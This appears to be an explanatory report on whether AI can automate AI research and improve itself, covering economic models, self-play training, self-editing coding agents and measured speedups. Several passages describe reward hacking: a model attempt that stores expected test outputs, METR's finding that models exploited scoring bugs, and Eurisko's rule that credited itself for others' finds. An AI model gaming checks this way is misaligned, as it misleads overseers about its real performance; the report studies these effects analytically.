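Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024, a period when computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. The more a company shifts towards computing as its relative price falls, the more easily computing must be able to replace staff. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and estimated *σ* at 2.58, which would make computing and staff good substitutes.

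They then tried a second model, in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current AI models. The best AI models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The estimate fell to −0.10. The second model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are perfect complements.

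One estimate allows an explosion and the other nearly rules it out, but the data aren't good enough to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training. The exact fraction does not affect the results, but keeping it constant amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. That number is one of the second model's two inputs, so they warn that the model's result could be badly wrong. The first model has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer.

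AI might get around the limit by learning more from small experiments. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size predicted the full-size result, the same chips could run a thousand times as many experiments. But a one-time gain of this kind would only raise the limit. To remove it, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

Training computation could also become the constraint, because some algorithms work well only at large scale. In an extreme version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability equals training computation multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training computation, whichever is smaller. With training computation at 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it any further adds nothing. They point out that researchers may have found such algorithms only because they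 expected more chips every year. With a fixed supply, researchers might look for different algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. But doubling may be too small a change to be useful. In the example above, twice as many researchers would raise effort by 46% with *σ* = 2 and by 33% with *σ* = 0.5, and managers could hardly judge that difference. Ten times as many would multiply effort by 4.3 with *σ* = 2 and by 1.8 with *σ* = 0.5. A laboratory that multiplied its AI workforce by ten on the same experimental chips could therefore tell whether it was close to the cap.

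### Steps that still need people

Choosing what to work on is the usual example of a step that AI cannot yet take over. Tadepalli models the limit that such steps set by dividing research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. If *h* is the share that only people can do, unlimited AI labour can raise research effort to at most

*M* = (1/*h*)<sup>1/(1−*σ*)</sup>

times what people achieve alone. Here *σ* measures how well one task can make up for another. If no task can replace any other, *σ* is zero and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, so with a fifth of the tasks left to people the limit is five. At 0.61, the value that Tadepalli uses, the limit is about 62, because plentiful work on the automated tasks partly makes up for scarce work on the rest.

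The loop can therefore keep going without full automation if the human share shrinks fast enough. To estimate how fast it shrinks, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and that research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the work people still do. A human share of 20% would fall to 8% after one doubling and to about 3% after two.

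As AI automates more tasks, it must also get more done per chip, because the same chips have to cover more work. The loop sustains itself only if both kinds of progress have a return above one. Tadepalli's central estimates of these returns are 3.45 for the range of tasks AI can do and, as mentioned earlier, 1.07 for efficiency. Both returns exceeded one in 49% of 200,000 simulations with varied assumptions. In another 37%, only efficiency fell short, and in 7%, only the range of tasks did. Tadepalli does not treat the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are too uncertain. The model also leaves out the computing that experiments need, so it cannot show whether that need would stop the loop.

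The figure of 3.45 probably makes the human steps look easier to automate than they are. A research director may need only an hour to choose between two projects, but the choice can depend on years of experience, and nobody may know for months whether it was right. METR's tasks are mostly well-defined, so a longer horizon on them is weak evidence that AI can make such choices well. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions by its models and by people is more direct evidence. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview beat the human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. AI judgement is evidently improving, though a single decision is much easier to score than a whole research programme.

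### Growth spurts

A loop can also stall with plenty of ideas, chips and people, because AI is better at improving some parts of a system than others. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Their main example is a system with two necessary processes whose computing costs add up. If *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub> are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency *A* is given by

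1/*A* = 1/*A*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*A*<sub>2</sub>.

Suppose each process costs 50 units of computing, and AI can repeatedly halve the cost of the second but do nothing about the first.

| Times AI has halved the second cost | Total cost | Second process's share | Efficiency gain from the next halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 75 | 33% | 20% |
| 2 | 62.5 | 20% | 11% |
| 3 | 56.3 | 11% | 6% |

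AI is as good at its job in the last row as in the first, but the benefit falls from 33% to 6%. Total cost cannot drop below 50, so the system can become at most twice as efficient. The share in the third column is also the elasticity that links the second process to the whole system. When this share falls from a half to a ninth, the feedback through AI loses more than three quarters of its strength. A loop that started well above the threshold could fall below it after two or three rounds.

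A component may also be close to its limit. Kernels are the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If they already reach 50% of the chip's maximum speed, even a perfect AI programmer can only double their speed. Anthropic's and METR's tests of AI on training code fit this pattern, since the gains were large on inefficient code and tiny on a recipe that volunteers had already optimised for two years. The tasks also differed, so limits may not explain the whole gap.

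Whether the loop continues after a spurt depends on what AI can improve next. Some algorithms have become thousands of times more efficient and may still have much room to improve. AI might also start to improve the process that had been holding the system back, which would lead to another spurt. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and least where they take many, as in designing a new architecture. Gains that moved on from kernels to architectures would be a sign that the loop was continuing, while gains that stayed in the same few components and shrank each year would be a sign that it was slowing down.

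### Eurisko, a program that improved its own rules

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat saw early gains fade in two of his programs. The first, AM, explored mathematics in the mid-1970s. It started with simple ideas about sets and used rules of thumb that Lenat had written to vary them and pick out the interesting results. It soon arrived at the concepts of numbers, multiplication and primes, and then slowed down. Lenat concluded that rules made for sets worked poorly on the new concepts and that AM needed to find new rules as it worked.

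Eurisko, which Lenat developed around 1980, could vary and test its own rules, then keep or discard them. Its greatest success was in a tournament of the war game Traveller, where players designed fleets under a fixed budget. Lenat won in 1981 with a fleet that he and Eurisko had designed, and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the tournament rules. By his own account, he regularly went through the program's results and removed rules he thought were bad. He credited the first win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and said neither could have won alone. One of Eurisko's new rules earned a nearly perfect rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable.

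*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), by Lenat and John Seely Brown, explains the early gains. AM stored each concept as a very short program in Lisp, which suits mathematics so well that a small random change often produced another meaningful concept. The rules of thumb were longer, and random changes usually ruined them. Lenat had to redesign how Eurisko stored its rules before the program could improve them. This resembles a growth spurt, because the program could improve its rules but depended on a person to improve the language in which it wrote them. Lenat decided that such programs lacked general knowledge, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter common sense by hand.

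Eurisko is good evidence that a program can rewrite its own rules for improvement and still stop improving. It is much weaker evidence about present systems, because a language model starts with broad knowledge from billions of pages of text, which Lenat thought Eurisko lacked, and can make purposeful changes to a program instead of random ones. Lenat's 60% contribution would have been hard to see from the tournament result, and the human share is still hard to see today when a company reports what its researchers achieved with AI.

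### The disagreement at the CSET workshop

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss how far AI could automate AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views fell into two groups. One group expected rapid progress to AI far beyond human ability, while the other expected slower progress that would level off with AI still short of people in some important areas.

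Participants often talked past each other because they pictured automation differently. In one picture, AI makes research 20% more productive, then 10 times as productive, then 100 times, and gets past each bottleneck before it slows progress much. The second starts the same way, but the research yields too little to keep the gains growing. In the third, a few steps resist automation and hold back everything else. In the last, which Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie", progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

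People who expected slow progress and people who expected fast progress could each explain away the other group's evidence. When a model struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, the slow group saw a sign of limited intelligence, while the fast group blamed poor software that someone would soon fix. When AI took over more research tasks, the fast group expected this to speed up the automation of the rest. The slow group replied that AI was taking over the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so fast progress would only bring it to the next bottleneck sooner. METR found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic, but this does not settle the disagreement, because one could still appear later.

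Some observations would be harder to explain away. Toner and colleagues arrange AI research on a ladder that goes from engineering, to running experiments, to proposing them, to setting the direction of research. If AI climbed each rung faster than the last, and companies gave more of their computing power to AI-designed experiments, the fast group would have the better case. If researchers kept discovering new work that AI could not do, that would support the expanding-pie view. If AI stalled for a long time below the upper rungs, that would support the slow group. However, clear evidence about the top rung may arrive only shortly before full automation. Participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that preparations should begin now.

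### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over much the same question in 2008, in a long exchange on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to redesign itself could go from modest ability to far beyond human level in weeks or even hours, and that a single project could leave the rest of the world behind. People have accumulated knowledge for thousands of years with brains of nearly the same design, but an AI could improve its own design, and each improvement would help it find the next. He compared this to a nuclear pile, in which a tiny change in the number of neutrons each fission passes on can determine whether the reaction dies out or grows.

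Hanson also thought that machine intelligence could make the economy grow far faster than ever before, but he disagreed that the growth would happen in one place. He thought ability comes mostly from many small pieces of knowledge, which different people and firms discover and then trade or copy. For the growth to happen in one place, one project would have to improve faster than everyone else combined, across thousands of unrelated skills, and he saw nothing in the history of innovation to suggest that a single design insight could achieve that.

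Hanson and Yudkowsky drew opposite lessons from Eurisko. Hanson agreed with Lenat that design is overrated and that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little. Yudkowsky answered that Eurisko had changed itself through simple rules and trial and error, without the insight of human designers. He argued that its failure was therefore little evidence about how a system that understood its own design would do.

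Large language models are evidence for Hanson's view that knowledge is important, since their abilities depend on enormous amounts of text written by people. Burtsev's scenarios, in which laboratories that learn from one another pass the threshold together, are also closer to Hanson's view. But Yudkowsky's argument depends on an AI that can understand and redesign itself without people, and no AI has yet been able to do that, so his central claim remains untested. It would gain support if one company's lead grew with every generation because of design changes that its own AI had found, while the company had no more chips or data than its rivals. Hanson's view would be the stronger one if rivals kept matching each advance within months and most gains came from data, chips and borrowed methods.

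## Why checkable answers matter for self-improvement

An improvement loop has to keep the changes that help and throw out the ones that don't. In programming and mathematics a machine can often do this sorting. In medicine or management, judging a result takes people and time. Many researchers therefore expect AI to drive its own progress first in fields with cheap and reliable checks. The argument has four premises:

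1. A loop needs a signal that separates better results from worse ones.
2. Where answers are checkable, a machine can supply that signal in bulk.
3. Training on the signal makes a model better at harder problems, beyond those it could already solve.
4. The supply of useful problems does not run out.

If all four conditions hold in a field, a company can use computing power to make a model more skilled in that field without waiting for people. This argument covers only self-training loops, in which people still design the training method. Whether the new skill also speeds up AI research is a separate question.

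### How a model learns from a verifier

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs problems and a way to check the final answers, but no worked solutions. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, define its aim as the highest average reward over the training problems and the answers the model gives to them. In a common version, the procedure compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem. One step works like this:

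1. The model writes several solutions to one problem, say eight.
2. The verifier gives each solution a reward *r*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose two are right.
3. The procedure converts each reward into an "advantage", *A* = (*r* − mean) / (standard deviation). Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
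4. The procedure adjusts the weights to make the text of the right solutions more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how far one step can go.

After many such steps, the model may get six of the eight right. A right solution then gets an advantage of only +0.58, while a wrong one gets -1.73. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that the minimum expected improvement from a problem is higher when its rewards vary more. Pass-or-fail rewards vary most when the model succeeds half the time. The most useful problems are therefore the ones the model sometimes solves, and these change as it improves.

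The verifier in this example looks only at the final answer, so a lucky guess earns as much as a sound derivation.

### Solving and checking

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists tasks that are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku puzzle takes many attempts to solve but only moments to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes seconds to propose but years to test.

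Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and the check can rank solutions by quality. Preparation can make a task easier to verify. For example, once someone has written thorough tests for a program, people can check it by running them instead of reading the code line by line.

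Wei supports the law by pointing out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. But he observes that a benchmark has to be easy to verify to become popular, so this record contains few tasks that could have counted against the law.

A model might also supply the signal itself, by grading its own answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how far that can go. If *J* is the average quality of a model's answers, and *J*<sub>kept</sub> the average quality after the model has filtered them by its own grades, the generation-verification gap is

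gap = *J*<sub>kept</sub> − *J*.

If 40% of a model's answers are right, but 55% of the answers it approves are right, the gap is 15 percentage points. Training the model on the approved answers can then raise its accuracy towards 55%.

Song and colleagues found that having models filter their own answers to trivia questions added less than one point to accuracy, even for a model with 72 billion weights that answered 41% correctly. A model that can't answer a question correctly is also unlikely to recognise the right answer. On small Sudoku puzzles, the same model solved 9%, and filtering added 17 points. Its smaller relatives gained almost nothing because they could not check the solutions themselves, though a short program could have done so perfectly. With a perfect outside checker, every approved answer is right, so filtering raises accuracy to 100% on any problem the model sometimes solves.

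Self-grading also becomes less useful with repetition. When Song and colleagues repeated the process on school mathematics, the gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion weights. The models' answers also became less varied. With many attempts at each problem, a model could solve fewer problems than before training, perhaps because it had rejected rare correct answers. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites similar evidence that models often make their reasoning worse when they revise it without outside feedback. A self-improvement loop can therefore start with a model's own judgement, but it probably needs better feedback to continue.

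### From proof checkers to a model's own opinion

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks the signals used in self-improvement loops from most to least reliable.

| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | Proof checker | Applies only to what someone can state formally |
| Execution feedback | Running a program against tests | A wrong program can pass |
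| Learned judge | A model trained to score answers | Cannot judge beyond its own competence |
| Intrinsic signal | The model's confidence, or agreement among its answers | Can reward confident mistakes |

Chen, Wang and Qu observe that self-improvement has been stronger with signals higher in this ranking. They call this a qualitative pattern, and one person classified the papers, so the ranking is better as a guide than as a measurement. In one experiment they cite, which tested the bottom row, models from three companies critiqued and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback, and the amount of new information per round fell by 55%. A single verification step in the third round restarted progress.

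The ranking has exceptions. For example, the survey covers a method that improves a model's programming by training it on its own samples, without a verifier. How far such gains can go is unknown.

Choosing what to research is harder to check than anything in the table. Chen, Wang and Qu divide the task into two parts. One part, judging a proposed direction, is partly checkable because researchers can compare a model's judgments with those of expert reviewers. The SoundnessBench benchmark does this with 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, and all twelve leading models tested were too optimistic.

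Deciding which questions to consider, and noticing when one is no longer worth answering, is the harder part. Every signal in the table measures answers to a question that has already been chosen. An AI that makes the same piece of code faster each month gets perfect feedback on the code's speed but none on whether the code still matters. A laboratory could therefore automate its experiments long before it could trust AI to set their direction.

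### Faulty tests and unchecked output

An automatic checker that grades many answers can also make many mistakes. Suppose a test runs a sorting program on three lists, and one of a model's eight attempts just stores the three expected results. That attempt passes, and the seven genuine attempts fail. The reward doesn't distinguish the shortcut from a real solution, so the shortcut gets an advantage of +2.65, the genuine attempts get −0.38 each, and training makes the shortcut more likely.

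This is reward hacking, and it happens in practice. In June 2025 METR reported that leading models got impossibly high scores on its tasks, in some cases by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. Learned judges have a similar weakness. Chen, Wang and Qu cite research in which training harder against such a judge first raised the real quality of the answers and then lowered it.

Developers can respond by repairing the tests, hiding some of them from the model, or using a proof checker. A proof checker removes most of the problem in mathematics, but it cannot check whether the formal statement matches the intended question. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) started with 5,000 problems that software had translated into formal language, then removed those that a language model judged impossible because of translation errors, leaving 3,323.

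Training can be unstable even when the reward is accurate. In another study in the survey, a coding model's success rate rose and then collapsed within a single training run, sometimes almost to zero, although the reward correctly recorded whether each program worked.

Without any check, a model trained on the output of earlier models risks model collapse, the loss of the rarer parts of what those models could produce. Suppose a model gives an unusual but correct answer 1% of the time, and its successor learns from 100 samples. There is a 37% chance that none of the samples contains that answer. The successor then has no example of it to learn from, and later generations are unlikely to recover it. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that even a very small share of machine-made data can cause this kind of damage.

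Other studies avoided collapse by mixing in real data or by filtering carefully. Chen, Wang and Qu conclude that fully closed loops degrade but that no practical system has to be fully closed. Nobody has established how much outside information a system needs to avoid degrading. A verifier supplies some of this information by rejecting wrong answers, but it cannot restore correct answers that the model has stopped producing.

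### Models that set their own problems

People wrote most of the problems used in this kind of training, and a model that improves quickly will use them up. *Absolute Zero* (2025) tested whether a language model could write its own. As the proposer, the model writes a short program and an input. A computer runs the program to find the output, then runs it again to check that the result doesn't change. As the solver, the same model works out the output from the program and input, the input from the program and output, or the program from example inputs and outputs.

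The proposer gets no reward if the solver always succeeds or always fails. Otherwise, its reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate. A task the solver gets right once in eight attempts gives a reward of 0.875, and one it gets right seven times gives 0.125. This pushes the proposer towards tasks that are hard but still possible.

A coding model with 7 billion weights improved from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests, although all its training tasks were about code. Comparable models that other groups trained on human-selected coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. Larger models gained more overall, with a gain of 13.2 points at 14 billion weights compared with 5.7 at 3 billion. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model levelled off, while the two larger ones were still improving after 200 training steps.

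These results support the premise that training carries over to harder or different problems. A serious objection is that pretraining had already exposed the model to a great deal of mathematics, so the new training may only have made existing abilities more reliable. The learning rule partly supports this objection, since a problem that the model never solves produces no training signal. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers broader support for the premise. It found that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which developers train largely with this method. That is good evidence that the training produces large gains, whether or not the models already had the abilities.

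One reply to the objection is to have the model practise on easier problems first. Bailey and colleagues had a model write easier versions of theorems it could not yet prove, practise on those, and return to the originals. A proof checker judged every attempt. After 200 rounds, this model of 7 billion weights had solved more of the 3,323 problems than a related model with 671 billion weights, which got four attempts at each. The comparison was uneven, because the small model had trained on these same problems and generated about 6.3 million attempts in all. But it did prove theorems it had failed to prove at the start, and it did better than the same model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

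### Whether the gains continue

Most self-improvement loops in which a model writes its own problems have levelled off early, and some have made the model worse, even though such a model would in principle never run out of problems.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also removed the outside checker. The system trains two copies of a model, a challenger that writes problems and a solver that answers them, and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. If five of eight attempts make the same mistake, training reinforces it. According to the *R-Zero* project page, the average score of a model with 4 billion weights rose from 27.1 to 34.3 in the first round and to 34.9 in the second, then fell to 34.6 in the third. *R-Diverse* (2026) ran the same method for longer. The model's mathematics score fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth, close to the 42.6 it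 had before this training.

Later systems were designed to delay the decline. R-Diverse discourages repetitive problems. *π-Play* (2026) adds a teacher that has access to information hidden from the student, and *Tool-R0* (2026) applies self-play to using software tools. Chu and colleagues train a judge alongside the challenger and the solver.

| Experiment | Training signal | Length | What happened |
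|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Running code | Over 200 steps | Smallest model levelled off, larger ones kept improving |
| Huang and colleagues | Majority vote | 3 rounds, later 5 | Most of the gain came in round 1, with a sharp fall after round 3 |
| *π-Play* | Better-informed teacher | 3 rounds | Most of the gain came in round 1, with little after round 2 |
| *Tool-R0* | Majority vote | 5 rounds | Larger model still improving |
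| *R-Diverse* | Majority vote | 5 rounds | Improved every round |
| Chu and colleagues | Judge trained in the loop | 10 rounds | Improved every round |
| Bailey and colleagues | Proof checker | 200 rounds | Still solving new problems late in the run |

The table shows that levelling off after two or three rounds is common but avoidable. We cannot tell from it which method is best, because the rounds differ in length and the methods were given different tests.

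Poor practice problems are a frequent cause of collapse. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) attributes the early collapses to problem-writers that drift towards trivial or unsolvable tasks. Bailey and colleagues saw a variant in which the problem-writer learned to produce long, convoluted statements that were hard enough to earn a reward but useless as practice. By the end, more than 80% of its problems had conclusions that strung alternatives together with "or". To remedy this, they added a third copy of the model, called the guide, which scored each problem on how clean it was and how relevant it was to the unsolved theorem.

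The guide needed human help. During a long trial run, the researchers checked the generated problems for flaws and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise those flaws, much as Lenat had removed Eurisko's bad rules. Being able to check answers reliably had not given them a reliable way to check the problems themselves. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) also separates the choice of which tasks enter training from the reward for solving them. Chen, Wang and Qu summarise its finding as a warning that collapse is the normal outcome if either one fails.

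J-Zero is the strongest challenge to the idea that self-training needs checkable answers. Its judge learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. For example, the solver's answer should beat the challenger's because only the solver has trained to answer well. After ten rounds, a model with 4 billion weights gained 9.5 points on tests with checkable answers and 11.2 on open-ended ones such as creative writing. With a fixed judge, the model stopped improving after about three rounds and ended 4.4 points lower on the open-ended tests.

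Some of the judge's training pairs were wrong at first. One type of pair assumes that an answer assembled from smaller steps is better than one written in one go. An outside model agreed with that ordering only 21% of the time in the first round, although agreement later reached 70 to 80%. The judge also began as an existing model trained to recognise good answers, so the system did not learn to judge quality from scratch. Other models score the open-ended tests, so part of the gain may reflect those models' preferences. Chu and colleagues have shown that small models can improve for ten rounds without checkable answers, but whether a trained judge could support a much longer run is an open question.

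### Whether discoveries have sped up

If ease of checking determines which fields speed up first, discoveries should already be accelerating where answers are easiest to check. In an August 2026 note for METR, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for this acceleration in public records from computer security, mathematics and algorithm design.

Security shows the clearest change. Testers can usually confirm a flaw in a program by triggering it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 security flaws in 2025 and 36 in 2026 by late June. The count for the encryption library OpenSSL rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 in 2026 by early August. AI is credited with most of both increases. Microsoft's count is running at about two and a half times its 2025 rate, but only 1.3% of its entries mention AI. The number of more serious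 flaws has grown less. One database recorded 45% more disclosed flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more flaws that attackers were known to have exploited. Attackers can first exploit a flaw months or years after its discovery, so the 10% figure may still rise.

METR thinks mathematics is probably accelerating but finds this hard to measure. New papers in combinatorics nearly doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 a month to 743. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that papers do not seem to contain more results than before and that errors in theorems have not become rarer since 2022. More papers could still mean more results in total, but neither the number of papers nor the number of results shows how much the results matter. Famous lists of open problems are a better guide to importance, and AI had helped settle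 three of the listed problems in 2026 by the time METR wrote its note. METR calls this weak evidence of acceleration.

None of the seven algorithm-design records that METR examined shows a clear acceleration, even though finding a faster program meets all five of Wei's conditions, including a score that ranks every attempt. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a recent jump. In a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which is not an unusually large improvement for that contest. A later claim of 1.83 seconds has no official recognition and may have relied on exploiting the rules.

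Easy checking is therefore not enough to predict which field speeds up first. METR suggests that people may have spent far more on finding security flaws. Anthropic alone has promised up to $100 million in usage credits for finding and fixing them. Models may also be less suited to optimisation, the records may be poor, or companies may keep their best algorithms secret. Secrecy is a plausible explanation for AI training improvements but a weak one for Stockfish, whose development is public.

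These explanations predict different things. If spending is the cause, spending a comparable amount on public optimisation problems should produce a jump in those records too. If secrecy is the cause, the jump should already be visible in the companies' own figures for training efficiency. Neither test would show whether checkable fields are ahead of the rest, because all three fields in METR's note are relatively easy to check. That would require measuring progress in fields where checking is slow, and METR points out that most science has no single number to track.

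## Software

Results in algorithm design are as easy to check as those in any field, yet its public records show no clear acceleration. The argument that software will be the first field to sustain its own improvement therefore also needs the premise that AI systems consist largely of code. Unlike getting better at chess, getting better at programming may make a model better at building models. Such a model can improve the scaffolding around a model, speed up training programs, or practise on programming problems to improve its own weights.

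### An agent that edits its own code

The best-known system for rewriting scaffolding is the Darwin Gödel Machine. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with a benchmark score.

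The system begins with one simple coding agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chances and having many children lowers them, but no agent's chance falls to zero.
2. It analyses the parent's benchmark logs and describes one new feature that might help.
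3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent tries ten benchmark tasks, and fifty more if it passes that stage. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The main benchmark was SWE-bench, which gives an agent a real software project and a bug report, then checks its fix with the project's tests. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of these tasks, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had made practical changes, such as editing single passages instead of rewriting whole files, and trying a problem several times before choosing the best attempt. A similar agent called SICA went from 17% to 53% on 50 SWE-bench tasks, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026).

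When Zhang and colleagues let only the original agent make the edits, progress soon tapered off. This suggests that the agents that had become better at coding were also better at improving agents. A single bad edit made later progress harder unless the system kept the archive, which let it recover. The best agent, for example, descends from two agents that scored worse than their own parents.

The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed fixed, as did the benchmark, the rule for choosing parents and the procedure for proposing features. The system therefore learned to make better use of the same model. Much of what it learned also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. But the original agent was deliberately minimal, and after two weeks of computing the evolved one only roughly matched the best open-source, human-designed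 agent for SWE-bench, so the system may mostly have rediscovered what engineers already knew.

### The 2026 successors

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent more evidence for each edit than the Darwin Gödel Machine, which worked from one failed attempt at a time. The newer system can compare an agent's attempts at two tasks, which helps to separate a recurring weakness from an accident. It can also show the agent how an agent from another branch of the archive handled the same task. Using an open model with 35 billion weights, the system raised the score on 60 SWE-bench tasks from 68.3% to 78.3%. An earlier method reached 73.3% with the same budget, a difference of only three tasks. The gap was much wider on Polyglot, where both methods started at 50.8% and the earlier one reached 77.9%, while the new one reached 93.2%. The agent evolved on Polyglot also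 improved on two benchmarks it had not seen, from 16.7% to 26.7% on one and from 41.7% to 55% on the other.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) went further in *Hyperagents* by letting the system edit the procedure that proposes improvements. Some of the resulting agents began to track their scores across generations and keep notes on what had worked.

One of their experiments resembles the swap test described earlier. They took improvement procedures that had evolved on two other tasks, predicting which papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for robots, and used them to build an agent that grades olympiad mathematics. Starting from the same simple agent, the evolved procedures produced a grader with a median accuracy of 62% after 50 rounds, while the original procedure's grader had a median of zero.

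The simple agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. When the researchers let the whole system edit itself for 200 rounds, it reached 61% starting from the original version and 64% starting from the evolved ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evolved procedures gave the system a head start, but there is no sign that they made progress keep speeding up, and *Hyperagents* does not claim this.

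The model's weights stayed fixed in these experiments too. A system called SIA can also change the weights, choosing at each step whether to rewrite the scaffolding or train the model further. On a legal classification task, it scored 50% with new scaffolding alone and 70% when it also trained the weights, according to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an online overview of the field. SIA's developers measured these gains on the tasks the system was optimising for, so it is unclear how much would carry over to new ones.

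### AlphaEvolve and the 1% gain

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, works on programs that people choose. A user supplies a starting program, instructions and an evaluator that scores each attempt. Language models then propose changes, the evaluator runs the new versions, and AlphaEvolve keeps the best ones in a database to start later rounds from (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026).

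One of those programs was a kernel that multiplies large matrices during the training of Gemini, Google's main language model. AlphaEvolve made the kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, according to Google DeepMind (2025). By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have accounted for about 5% of the training time, so no speedup of the kernel could have saved more than that.

This is almost certainly a net gain. Saving 1% of a $500 million training run is worth $5 million. AlphaEvolve also reduces weeks of expert work on a kernel to days of automated experiments.

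The feedback is much weaker. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, making training 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By the rough estimates given earlier, a full point makes research 3% to 9% more productive, so 0.065 points would make it 0.2% to 0.6% more productive. With a return to research of 1, that would eventually raise efficiency by another 0.2% to 0.6%, and each later round would add less. The total gain, including the original 1%, would level off at 1.2% to 2.4%.

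AlphaEvolve now has many more uses. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes it as a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips, and one of its circuit designs is going into the next generation of chips. It also found better rules for managing cached data in two days, which had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, probably because that code had more room for improvement than Gemini's. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that a different system, at Meta, has written kernels that run 1.2 to 17 times as fast as standard versions. These savings are substantial, but their effect on AI progress depends on how much each one reduces the total cost of training. *AlphaEvolve* (2026) does not report a further cut in Gemini's training time.

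### From 3 times to 52 times

Anthropic's speed test for training code, described earlier, is useful because each new Claude model gets the same starting program and must pass the same correctness checks. The program runs on an ordinary processor, not on AI chips. Clark's *Automating AI Research* lists four results.

| Date | Model | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 2.9 times |
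| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5 times |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 times |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 52 times |

Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude has therefore gone from somewhat below that level to far above it in less than a year. But the rate of improvement has not clearly increased. The speedup grew by roughly 20% to 35% a month between successive results, and grew fastest in the first interval. These results also can't show whether each model helped Anthropic build the next one sooner, because AI companies were adding staff and chips throughout this period.

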